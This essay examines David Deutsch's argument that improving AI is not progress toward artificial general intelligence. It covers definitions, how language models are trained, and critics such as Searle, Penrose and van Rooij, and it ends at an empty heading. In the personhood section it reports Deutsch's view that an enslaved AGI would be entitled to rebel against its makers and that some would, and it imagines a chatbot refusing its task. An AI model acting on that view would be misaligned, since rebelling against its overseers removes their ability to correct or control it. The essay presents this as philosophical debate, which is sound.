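# Does progress in AI lead to general intelligence? David Deutsch's argument and its critics

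## What are narrow AI and general AI, and what would a path between them be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer program with the general intellectual ability of a human. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a much wider field that also includes chess programs, translation software and chatbots. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, notes in a brief that several AI companies have said they intend to build AGI. People usually assume that these companies will do so by improving the systems they already have.

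David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computation, rejects that assumption. He thinks people will one day build AGI, but Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises one of his talks as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". Much of the dispute over this claim depends on what "AI" and "AGI" mean and what would count as a path from AI to AGI.

### Where the name AGI came from

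The founders of the field did not distinguish narrow AI from general AI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy et al. (1955) asked for two months and ten men to work on the conjecture that one can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in one summer. According to the roboticist Brooks (2018), the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers to the field for its first sixty years.

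Early AI programs fell well short of general AI. One of the best known, the General Problem Solver, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs) and sums in which letters stand for digits. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that it learned nothing from solving these problems and that its rigidity limited the kinds it could solve. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts that most researchers turned to programs for particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general AI had proved so hard to build. These programs often worked very well, and "AI" came to refer to them.

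People still pursuing the original goal therefore needed another term. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using the existing phrase "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", would insult the builders of a program as strong as the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. None of them knew that Mark Gubrud had used the new phrase in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future weapons and arms races.

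Deutsch gives much the same account in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He wrote that adding the G let people talk about the real thing again, but also led them to think of an AGI as "just a smarter species of chatbot".

### What the terms mean

A narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a bounded set of tasks. "Narrow" refers to the system's breadth, not its skill. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays better than almost any human but does nothing else. A system that was mediocre at nearly everything would be more general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" in a Google DeepMind scheme that grades performance and generality separately.

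AGI has two quite different meanings in this debate. Most people in the industry define it by performance, as a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Their definitions differ in which tasks they include. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead require a system to match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. They draw these skills from the psychology of intelligence testing, group them into ten areas such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weight each area equally. They exclude specialised know-how that earns money. A system could therefore do a great deal of paid work and still fall short on their scale, for instance because it could not form new long-term memories.

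In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten faculties, though not the same ten. They propose giving identical tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plotting where in the human range a system falls on each faculty. They state explicitly that their scheme concerns what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. This is also true of the other performance definitions.

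In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of what is there, how it works and why. This differs from the ability to predict. A table of dates may forecast every solar eclipse for a century without mentioning that the Moon passes in front of the Sun. AGI in Deutsch's sense is a program that can create any explanation a human can and that chooses its own problems. He thinks the ability to create explanations is what makes somebody a person, so such a program would be a person too, with a person's rights. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also decline to play, or drop a winning line in mid-game because another looked more interesting.

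Deutsch's definition and the performance definition each include some minds that the other excludes, so his is not just a stricter version. Deutsch holds that some prehistoric people had the full mental potential of modern humans but invented almost nothing, generation after generation. By his definition they were general intelligences, but they would have done very badly on a test that Hendrycks and colleagues designed around a well-educated adult. An AGI that refused to take the test would also do very badly on it.

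The opposite mismatch matters more for this debate. Suppose a company installs a system that does most of its office work. It keeps the accounts, drafts contracts, answers customers and repairs the software at least as well as a skilled employee, and it can work for weeks without help. But every task comes from someone else, through a manager's request or a standing instruction. The system never takes up a question on its own just because the question is a good one, such as why the firm's way of forecasting sales makes no sense.

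If this system did equally well at most other paid work, it would be an AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by Deutsch's, because he says human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", as quoted in The Decoder. Its owners could instruct it to look for problems, and it might return an excellent list. Deutsch could reply that looking for problems had then become another assigned task. A critic could respond that evolution and upbringing also assign people many of their motives.

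Further tests of the office system would not settle which verdict is correct. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats such split verdicts as the mark of a contested concept, which rival parties keep using in their own favour while knowing that others dispute it. Its example is a research team's 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

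Besides choosing a definition, Deutsch makes a factual claim that getting better at such tasks brings a system no closer to creating explanations and choosing problems. Assessing that claim requires knowing how developers make these systems.

### How developers make a current model

Most of the systems at issue are large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. An LLM is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and through these adjustments the network learns to pick out useful patterns in its data. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry into it by hand.

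Training starts with the prediction of text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training program then looks up which word actually came next and computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that word:

penalty = −ln(probability of the actual next word)

The penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave the right word a probability of 0.9, and about 1.6 if the probability was only 0.2. The algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process over an enormous amount of text. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the training data for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models.

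A network that has had only this training continues text. When given a question, it may answer, or it may produce five more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further. Paid workers compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developers use these choices to make similar answers more likely. They also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. When a computer can check the result (a sum has a known answer, a piece of code must pass its tests), the reward can be based directly on the check, and developers can train the model on a very large number of problems without a human judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to this later training and to the extra computation that lets a model work through intermediate steps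 before it answers, and a smaller share than before to sheer size.

Finally, developers give the model the means to act. A program gives the model a task, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes, such as a web search or a change to a file, and returns the results until the task is done. A model that works this way is called an agent. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later model, that model can carry out loosely specified engineering work for days in the company's own testing and direct hundreds of subordinate agents as it does so.

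Before each stage of training, people choose its objective, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as reward or prediction error.

A chess engine has this feature in a purer form. The possible continuations from any position form a finite tree, far too big to search in full, and the engine has to find a branch that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. Many engines now use a neural network to judge positions, but the goal has not changed. Deutsch argues that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to branches likely to reach that goal.

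An LLM is broader than the engine, which only takes in a position and outputs a move. A network that must predict the next word of a court judgment, and then the next line of a geometry proof, will predict better if it has learned some law and some geometry. Training on one fixed objective therefore produces many skills that nobody listed beforehand. "Narrow AI" is an awkward label for such a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses the term "general-purpose AI", which doesn't imply that the system is an AGI in either sense.

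### What "path" could mean

Calling these systems a path to AGI may mean that they will turn into it. On this view, today's models are early and incomplete AGIs, and a later model of the same general type, with more computation and better training, will be a complete one. Google DeepMind's grading scheme reflects this view. Its levels for general systems run from "Emerging" through "Competent", which requires the performance of a median skilled adult on most tasks, up to "Superhuman". The systems of about 2024 were at the "Emerging" level. If AGI is a matter of performance, then whether AI is moving up these levels is largely a question of measurement. But by Deutsch's definition of AGI, a system might rise several levels and still pursue only the goals that people had set for it.

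A more modest claim is that present AI supplies parts of a general mind. Such a mind would presumably need to recognise objects, follow speech and recall facts, and its builders might take these abilities from existing systems and add whatever was missing. Pennachin and Goertzel granted that work on separate subproblems helps to some extent, but less than most researchers believed. They argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. Wang likewise names compatibility as the chief difficulty for projects that develop functions separately and connect them afterwards. Deutsch writes more bluntly that giving AIs "more and more predetermined functionalities" will not make them general. His objection is to the idea that the parts are enough, and it leaves open whether a program that already had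 the missing ingredient could make good use of an existing speech recogniser.

AI might also help people find out how to build an AGI without being an early form of one, just as microscopes helped biologists discover how cells divide. AI developers already track how much their models speed up AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, though the model could still help them considerably. Deutsch's view allows for this kind of help. He has called it plausible that a single idea separates us from AGI, and a person looking for that idea can use software to test arguments or find forgotten papers.

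If a program worked out by itself what creativity is, and could explain it, it would have created one of the hardest kinds of explanation. By Deutsch's standard only an AGI can do that, so the program could hardly count as a mere tool. A blind search could still be a tool if it found a working AGI without anyone, including the program, understanding why it worked. Evolution produced human beings in roughly that way.

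One can therefore answer the main question differently for each meaning without contradiction. A researcher may believe that no LLM will ever become an AGI and that little of its machinery would be useful inside one, yet still expect LLMs to bring AGI closer by helping the people looking for it work faster. In his statement about progress, Deutsch plainly denies that AI systems are turning into AGI, but it is less clear how far he also denies their usefulness as tools.

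## What does Deutsch say about AI and AGI?

Deutsch uses AI every day and expects it to speed up human progress a great deal. He also thinks that improving it does nothing to bring AGI closer. He held that view well before ChatGPT appeared, and it consists of four claims:

1. AGI is possible, and people will build it one day.
2. An AGI would differ in kind from all other computer programs.
3. Better AI is not progress towards AGI.
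4. The missing piece is a philosophical idea about how creativity works.

Someone who runs an AI company could easily accept that AGI is possible and reject all the rest.

### From *The Beginning of Infinity* to the Cambridge talk

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch defined a person as a "universal explainer", an entity that can in principle create and understand any explanation. Brett Hall, who interviewed Deutsch with the investor Naval Ravikant in *The Deutsch Files I*, calls this definition the book's most profound insight. The definition doesn't mention brains or human beings, so it also covers an AGI.

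A year later, Deutsch asked why nobody had built an AGI in *Creative blocks*, published in the magazine *Aeon*. He thought the idea of a thinking machine had split intellectuals into two camps, one holding that AGI was impossible and the other that it was imminent. He wrote that "both were mistaken," as quoted by a reader on the forum LessWrong in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*.

He answered the first camp with the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can simulate any finite physical process, including whatever a brain does. He challenged the optimists on their record. Alan Turing had predicted in 1950 that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In the version of the essay that the Oxford Martin School published, Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress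 whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

The LessWrong reader disagreed, citing probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. Deutsch could accept that these were an advance in AI and still deny that they were an advance in AGI. But then his claim of "no progress" depends on his view of general intelligence as well as on the historical record. Somebody who thinks that general intelligence consists of abilities such as reasoning under uncertainty would see a good deal of progress in the same sixty years.

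Deutsch blamed the failure on bad philosophy. He called the problem of developing AGI "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". He thought researchers mistakenly believed that a mind learns by somehow turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. He wrote that trying to build an AGI on this belief is like trying to cure infectious diseases by balancing the body's humours. He preferred Karl Popper's account, in which people guess and then look for errors in their guesses.

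Deutsch also thought that a single idea might be enough to create AGI. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so he inferred that the information behind this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concluded that the answer "cannot be all that difficult", though the idea would have to be one of the best anyone has ever had.

This inference is weak. A small change to a long program can have a large effect because the rest of the program is already there. Humans and chimpanzees share most of the machinery of vision, memory and movement, and the few genetic differences may produce creativity only when they act on all of it. In that case, the missing idea could be short, but building an AGI could still take a great deal of work.

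By 2019 Deutsch was writing less about the missing idea and more about AI developers' methods. An ordinary program has what he calls a specifiable functionality, meaning that someone can state in advance what counts as a successful output for a given input. A programmer writing tax software knows what the bill should be for a given income and can check that the software calculates it correctly. But nobody could have written such a specification for discovering natural selection without having already discovered it.

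Deutsch concluded that people who want to build an AGI will have to give up setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He said that an old teaching acronym for computers, TOM, or Totally Obedient Moron, still described every existing program. An AGI would be the opposite, which he called DATA, a Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application.

Deutsch made the same contrast in a talk over Skype to an audience at Trinity College, Cambridge, probably in 2019 or 2020. Siskin, who organised the event, lists among the talk's points that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that there is no sign that it is imminent, and that "qua computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI".

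### After ChatGPT

Deutsch developed this position when the best-known AI systems were chess engines and voice assistants. LLMs were a harder case because users can ask them about almost anything. He discussed their limits with Lulie Tanett in the 2023 podcast *AGI (with David Deutsch)* and later told Naval and Hall that his view was fundamentally unchanged.

The quality of ChatGPT surprised Deutsch, who had expected to wait decades for a chatbot that good. He was using it many times a day and still finding new uses, although it often gave wrong answers with great confidence. But he did not think it had crossed any threshold. He compared the improvement to changing to an electric car, which suddenly gives the driver all the acceleration anyone could want. When asked whether the system was becoming more intelligent, he replied that it "never was intelligent".

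Deutsch's main example came from asking ChatGPT to generate a photorealistic image of Socrates sitting with the young Plato and other friends. It put Socrates on a sort of throne. Deutsch asked it to bring Socrates down to the level of the others and make Plato a bit taller, adding that Plato was a wrestler. In the new image, Socrates was lower but still towered over everyone, and Plato was bare-chested and muscular. Three or four more requests failed to restore Plato's clothes. Deutsch said that even the worst human artist understands an instruction to change one thing into another. He took these mistakes as a sign that the program did not grasp what the task was about.

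The story is weaker evidence than Deutsch suggests. On his own view, an image generator that followed every such instruction perfectly would be better AI but no closer to an AGI. Failure to follow them can hardly be strong evidence that a generator lacks understanding, since he would not count success as evidence that it understands.

Deutsch complained in Sana's 2025 podcast episode *The beginning of infinity*, which shares its title with his book, that people take him to be "down on LLMs" because he keeps saying that they are nothing like an AGI. He said LLMs are going in "a great direction", which he hopes will continue, but that it is "almost the opposite" of the direction toward AGI. He estimated that they let him write perhaps twice as fast. If people use AI sanely, he expects it to greatly increase the rate of progress, as printing, computers and the internet did.

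These two opinions are compatible because Deutsch thinks people spend much of their time on work that needs no creativity. When he adds 357 to 753 in his head, he is following a mindless procedure with a well-defined goal. A gardener, by contrast, has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and keeps forming new guesses about it while working. Deutsch would happily leave work like the addition to software. He told Naval and Hall that this would increase the amount of creativity in the world, but that the extra creativity would come from the people freed from such work.

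Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, asked Deutsch what would count as a sign that AGI was coming. Deutsch answered that the sign would be a published theory, not something in a machine. The theory would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it. He added that he wants to see this theory more than he wants to see an actual AGI, which would be "just a person".

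Deutsch seems to have said little in public about AI or AGI in 2026. The University of Oxford's discussion programme *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* lists him as its speaker on 30 July, under the title "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence". Nothing in the title suggests that he has changed his mind.

Deutsch told Naval and Hall in 2023 that if chatbots proved the Riemann conjecture, a famous statement about prime numbers, "then I'm wrong". Kit Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had produced with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Deutsch does not appear to have responded by early December.

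### How the four claims fit together

Better AI could bring AGI nearer even if an AGI would differ in kind from other programs. Ice differs in kind from water, but cooling water is still progress towards ice. AI systems might likewise improve gradually until they could create explanations.

Deutsch needs a further reason to rule out the possibility that progress in AI will lead to AGI, and his reason concerns how developers improve AI. He argues that they make a program better at pursuing a goal they have chosen, whereas an AGI must be able to question and replace its goals. If he is right, improving AI moves it further from AGI.

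Deutsch's wording varies in strength. "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" means only that AGI gets no nearer, while "almost the opposite" could mean that developers are moving away from it. The stronger reading makes sense if it describes the programs, and each improvement makes them better at staying on a set task. It is much less plausible as a claim about humanity's prospects of building AGI, because better chatbots don't stop anyone from working out a theory of creativity, and Deutsch would hardly praise their direction if he thought they did.

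He has also been less consistent about whether people need that theory at all. In 2012 he called philosophical progress a prerequisite for developing AGI. In 2019 he considered whether people could instead get AGIs to evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He wrote that if this experiment succeeded, it would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to reach that result without creating vast suffering. But he did not rule out success, which would mean that people could create an AGI without a theory of creativity, though not ethically.

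### What he does not claim

Deutsch does not think that today's AI research is on the way to AGI, although he calls AGI inevitable, has said that a single idea may be all that is missing, and praises LLMs. He expects AGI to come because people will eventually understand creativity, and he sees no sign that training larger or better models is helping them do so. He is hopeful about what AGI will bring, and John Brockman, who edited the book that contains the 2019 essay, introduced him as more or less on the side of those who think human-level AI promises a better world.

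Deutsch has consistently opposed the view that machines cannot think, though some readers may assume he holds it. He told Sana that the hardware of a human brain, a chess engine and an LLM differs only in speed and memory, since each runs on a universal computer. The other differences are in their programs, and an AGI is the one kind of program that "we don't understand even in principle". If a developer found that program, it could run on an ordinary computer.

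He has not said that AGI is centuries away either. In 2025 he wished for theoretical progress that would let him even estimate whether it will take a long or short time. Nobody can tell in advance when someone will have the missing idea. His remark in the Cambridge talk that AGI is not imminent is consistent with this if he meant that nothing suggests it is about to arrive. The remark would be harder to defend as a forecast, because by his own account nobody knows enough to make one.

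### Why an AGI would be a person

Deutsch bases personhood on the ability to create explanations because he thinks this ability is what matters about people, both morally and intellectually. He considers the material a person is made of irrelevant. In the 2012 essay he wrote that defining personhood by something like carbon content would be racist, because it would favour organic brains over silicon ones.

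Many philosophers would reject Deutsch's starting point, because they base moral status on the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. He does accept that there are good reasons to protect various other entities from harm, but he thinks calling an ape or a corporation a person is only a way of honouring it.

Deutsch would grant an AGI rights without first requiring proof that it is conscious. When Sana's interviewers asked whether a theory of AGI would also explain consciousness, he said that nobody can tell until the theory exists. But he would be very surprised if creativity, free will and consciousness turned out to be independent, because it would be too much of a coincidence for them all to have evolved at the same time. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings have rights could agree with everything he says about creativity and still want better evidence that an AGI would be conscious.

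If Deutsch is right, the person is the running program and not the computer, so taking the computer away would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. In 2012 he raised some puzzles about copying that he did not try to solve. He asked whether an AGI copied onto a second machine is one person or two while both programs are still executing identical steps, and whether they get one vote or two. He also asked whether a billion AGIs made by a rogue programmer would all get the vote.

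By 2025 he thought that such copying would be rare, because an AGI would own the computer it ran on and would have to obtain another for its copy, which would then be a rival for its ideal job. When Hellermark suggested that a billion minds like Deutsch's would be a massive advantage for humanity, Deutsch replied that two might be, but that people are valuable because they differ from one another and exact copies would all do the same thing. Yet he had noted in his earlier essay that copies become different through random choices or different experiences, so a billion copies that started work on different problems would soon differ.

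Because Deutsch regards AGIs as people, he sees no reason why having more of them should be better than having more humans. He thinks having more humans is good, but not a transformation. A company could employ an AGI, but would have to respect its rights as an employee. An AGI might think faster on faster hardware, but he expects humans to use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking.

Deutsch applies the same view to how people should treat a running AGI. He compares creating one to raising a child, and he thinks controlling it through a stream of rewards and punishments would poison its creativity. He blames such treatment for the lack of invention in prehistory, when children grew into adults who "had in effect been reduced to AIs". He does not extend this concern to present systems. Giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird, he writes, but it does not harm Siri, because Siri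 has no creativity to suppress.

Deutsch thinks an enslaved AGI would be entitled to rebel, and he expects some would. He thinks AGIs could be dangerous in exactly the way humans are, and he proposes giving them full human rights and bringing them up as members of an open society. Brockman warned that several other contributors to the book would consider it dangerous to give AGIs so much freedom. Whether Deutsch's proposal works depends on how much an AGI would resemble a human child in other respects, such as caring what the people around it think, which the ability to create explanations does not guarantee.

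Deutsch's insistence on freedom also helps explain why he doubts that a company will produce an AGI by improving its products. In the conversation with Naval, Hall imagined that OpenAI's programmers had built a chatbot that refused to chat. Hall said it might well be an AGI, but the programmers would throw it away as a failure. Deutsch agreed, and asked how anyone could test it. Refusal alone would prove very little, because a fault could also stop a chatbot from responding.

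## Must AGI be possible, and is generality all or nothing?

Deutsch is confident that people will one day build an AGI because of the universality of computation. From the fact that computers can run any program, he infers, more controversially, that minds can understand any explanation. If he is right about that too, a mind is either fully general or not general at all, so an AI system cannot gradually become a person.

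### The argument from physics

Deutsch went through the argument for the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. It has four steps:

1. Universal computers exist. Given the right program, such a machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A laptop comes very close, though it has a finite memory and will eventually break down.
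2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. A brain is a finite physical system.
4. Some program would therefore make a universal computer do what a brain does, including create explanations.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Alan Turing had analysed what a person could work out by following rules with pencil and paper. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) turned this into the physical claim that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". He pointed out that classical physics and Turing's machine do not obey this principle, because classical quantities vary continuously while the machine works in discrete steps. He therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it fits the principle. Roger Penrose, who later became a leading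 opponent of the idea that a computer could think as people do, submitted the paper to the Royal Society on Deutsch's behalf.

An AGI would not need a quantum computer, because an ordinary computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, though it may take enormously longer. Some people have suggested that the brain uses quantum computation, which Deutsch doubts. Even if it does, a suitable program for an ordinary computer still exists, but it might be too slow to be practical.

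*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes Deutsch as writing that he proved the universality of computation in the 1980s. He proved it within quantum theory, which physicists have yet to combine with gravity, but that gap is unlikely to matter for anything as warm and slow as a brain. He was more modest in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he said nobody can prove that simulating a brain is possible without doing it, or at least having a design that provably works. He argued that people who call it impossible cannot explain what would prevent it. Without such an explanation, he said, one might as well claim that a robot reciting a script had replaced Patel a minute earlier.

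### What the argument leaves out

The argument shows that a program exists, but not how to find it. Deutsch illustrated the difference by telling Naval and Hall that *On the Origin of Species* is somewhere in the space of all hundred-page books. Darwin did not find it by searching that space, and nobody could have. With 2,000 characters to a page and 30 possible characters, the number of such books has about 295,000 digits. The program for a mind is likewise one string among a vast number of possible strings.

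The argument also doesn't show that anyone could run the program fast enough to be useful. A program that tracked every molecule in a brain would count, even if it took a billion years to produce one thought. Deutsch deliberately treats limits of time and memory as separate from limits on what a computer can compute. That makes sense for a physicist asking what nature allows, but an engineer also needs a program that can run in the time and memory available.

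The psychologist Steven Pinker made this point to Deutsch in conversation, saying that no company will approach AGI by building a universal Turing machine. Deutsch agreed. The machine does not come with the ability to speak a language or solve physics problems, and he said the real difficulty is "creating the knowledge to write the program". Someone who expects ever-larger LLMs to become AGIs can accept everything in the argument so far.

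### Searle and Penrose

The philosopher John Searle pointed out that people used to compare the mind to steam engines and later to telegraph systems, and he thought the computer was just the next such metaphor. In the essay that the Oxford Martin School published, Deutsch replied that universality follows from the known laws of physics and so is not a metaphor.

That reply doesn't address another of Searle's objections, that a simulation of something is usually not the thing itself. A simulated rainstorm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculator really does add, and explaining is similar. If a simulated astronomer worked out why the night sky is dark, other astronomers could read the explanation and check it. Searle's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the simulated astronomer would feel anything than against the claim that it could explain things.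 Deutsch does not separate the two claims, and he told Pinker that there is nothing in his own head but computation.

Penrose objects to the second step of the argument. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their thinking cannot consist of following such rules. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) notes that Penrose allows that thought may be some kind of computation, but not a kind that a Turing machine can perform. If he is right, physics must include processes that no ordinary computer can simulate.

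Gödel's theorem is poor evidence for such processes. A mathematician can tell that Gödel's statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Nobody knows this about whatever rules govern a human brain, and mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose would have a much better case if somebody found a process in the brain that no computer could simulate, but nobody has.

Deutsch sometimes sounds rather like Penrose. He told Naval and Hall that nobody can define creativity, because a program built to the definition would be stuck inside a formal system. He said that a program that knew only the usual axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem. (Logicians can in fact derive the theorem from those axioms, though not the particular statement that Gödel constructed.) But an AGI would be a program too, and its computer would follow fixed rules at every step. This is compatible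 with his argument if the machine's fixed rules do not limit the ideas that the program can form. A computer can store a set of axioms, find a fault in them and replace them without changing its basic instructions. But if fixed rules do not limit an AGI's ideas, the fact that an LLM runs on them does not show that it cannot be creative.

### Could a machine learn the program from examples?

Some cognitive scientists accept that thinking is computation but deny that anyone can build a human-like mind by machine learning. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" and offers a mathematical proof that machine learning can't produce such a mind.

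They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia also has access to perfect examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program, below a certain size, that satisfies:

probability of a human-like response ≥ chance level + a small margin

The chance level is the number of human-like responses to a situation divided by the total number of possible responses. If 10 responses out of 1,000 would pass, Ingenia's program has to do slightly better than 1 per cent. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. The method does not have to succeed every time.

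Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this task is intractable, meaning that the time or the number of examples it needs grows too fast with the complexity of the situations for any computer to handle. Their argument uses another problem that theorists already consider intractable. In that problem, a solver receives inputs with yes-or-no answers and must say whether some small, efficient program gets every answer right or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

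Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. The solver could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than chance, that would show that a perfect program existed, and repeated failure would show that none did. Ingenia's method would then solve the intractable problem efficiently, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

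Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. The proof starts with examples of human behaviour but then allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the output of a cryptographic function designed to hide every pattern. The theorem therefore shows only that no method can learn everything, which researchers had known since the 1980s. The same reasoning would imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which neural networks had learned to do by 2012.

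Defenders of the proof could say that people can carry out any algorithm by hand, so human behaviour includes patternless output too. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that a machine could probably learn much more easily from examples that include the written steps. He claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour is unlearnable.

In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds that a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If the task were intractable for every physical process, their appearance would have been an exponentially unlikely accident. This counts against the broad claim that nobody can feasibly create a human-like mind. It counts less against the narrower claim about learning from examples, since evolution did not work from a record of human behaviour.

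Van Rooij and Guest still object to using AI models as shortcuts in psychology. Radboud University's summary of their 2026 paper quotes van Rooij warning against treating AI as "a cheat code".

Even a sound version of the proof would barely weaken Deutsch's position. Ingenia has many examples but no explanation of how a mind works, and Deutsch expects AGI to come from such an explanation. He also doesn't think an AGI has to behave like a typical human.

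### From any program to any explanation

Deutsch told Patel that an AGI could not be fundamentally more intelligent than a human, because a brain is a universal computer. It differs from other computers only in speed and memory, and people can add more of both. Patel doubted that adding them would be easy. The astronomer Martin Rees has a deeper objection, that aliens may grasp ideas as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that any special organ for such ideas would be a computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could send the same signals, so a human could acquire the ability.

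This argument doesn't justify its step from what a brain could run to what a mind can understand. A cheap laptop can in principle run the best chess program ever written, but that does not improve the weak one already installed. Similarly, somebody with enough paper and time could work through every step of an alien's thinking and reach the alien's answer without understanding it. To show that people can understand any idea, Deutsch needs both the brain and the program it runs to be universal, and Turing's work doesn't establish that the program is.

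Deutsch also argues on philosophical grounds that people should not accept a limit on understanding unless somebody can explain why it exists. Mathematicians have explained why undecidable statements can be neither proved nor disproved, but nobody has given such an explanation for the truths that Rees imagines. The lack of an explanation is a good reason not to assume a limit, though it does not prove that there is none. Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble.

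In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that universality tends to arrive in a single jump. Number systems are an example. Roman numerals are much shorter than tally marks, but going beyond a few thousand requires either new symbols or a long row of Ms, a thousand of them for a million. A small change in the rules, making a digit's value depend on its position, removed this limit, so ten digits are enough to write any whole number compactly.

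Computers made the same kind of jump. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage designed a Difference Engine that could calculate only certain mathematical tables. He then designed an Analytical Engine, which he never finished. It would have been universal, because its user could have programmed it with punched cards.

Deutsch thinks the ability to explain works like this too. When Hall asked whether personhood might come in degrees, Deutsch said he did not think there were levels "in any serious sense". Early people may have had less memory or used simpler sentences, but he called that a twofold or fivefold difference in efficiency. He guesses that *Homo erectus*, an ancestor of modern humans, was already a person about two million years ago. He bases this partly on the linguist Daniel Everett's theory that the species had language, though he admitted he had only watched a video about the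 theory.

The comparison with numbers and computers has a weakness. Mathematicians can state exactly what a universal number system must represent and what a universal computer must compute. Nobody can do the same for explanations, which Deutsch says nobody can define. So he has no comparable way to check that humans have made the jump to universality, or that an AI system has not.

Even if universality is all or nothing, people may approach it gradually. The Difference Engine was not partly universal, but Babbage's work on it led him to design the Analytical Engine, which would have been universal. Deutsch could answer that Babbage needed a new idea, and that adding more wheels to the first machine would not have made it universal. But this claim about how machines become universal doesn't follow from universality being all or nothing. Training might also make an AI system universal without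 anyone intending it.

### Pinker's doubts about general intelligence

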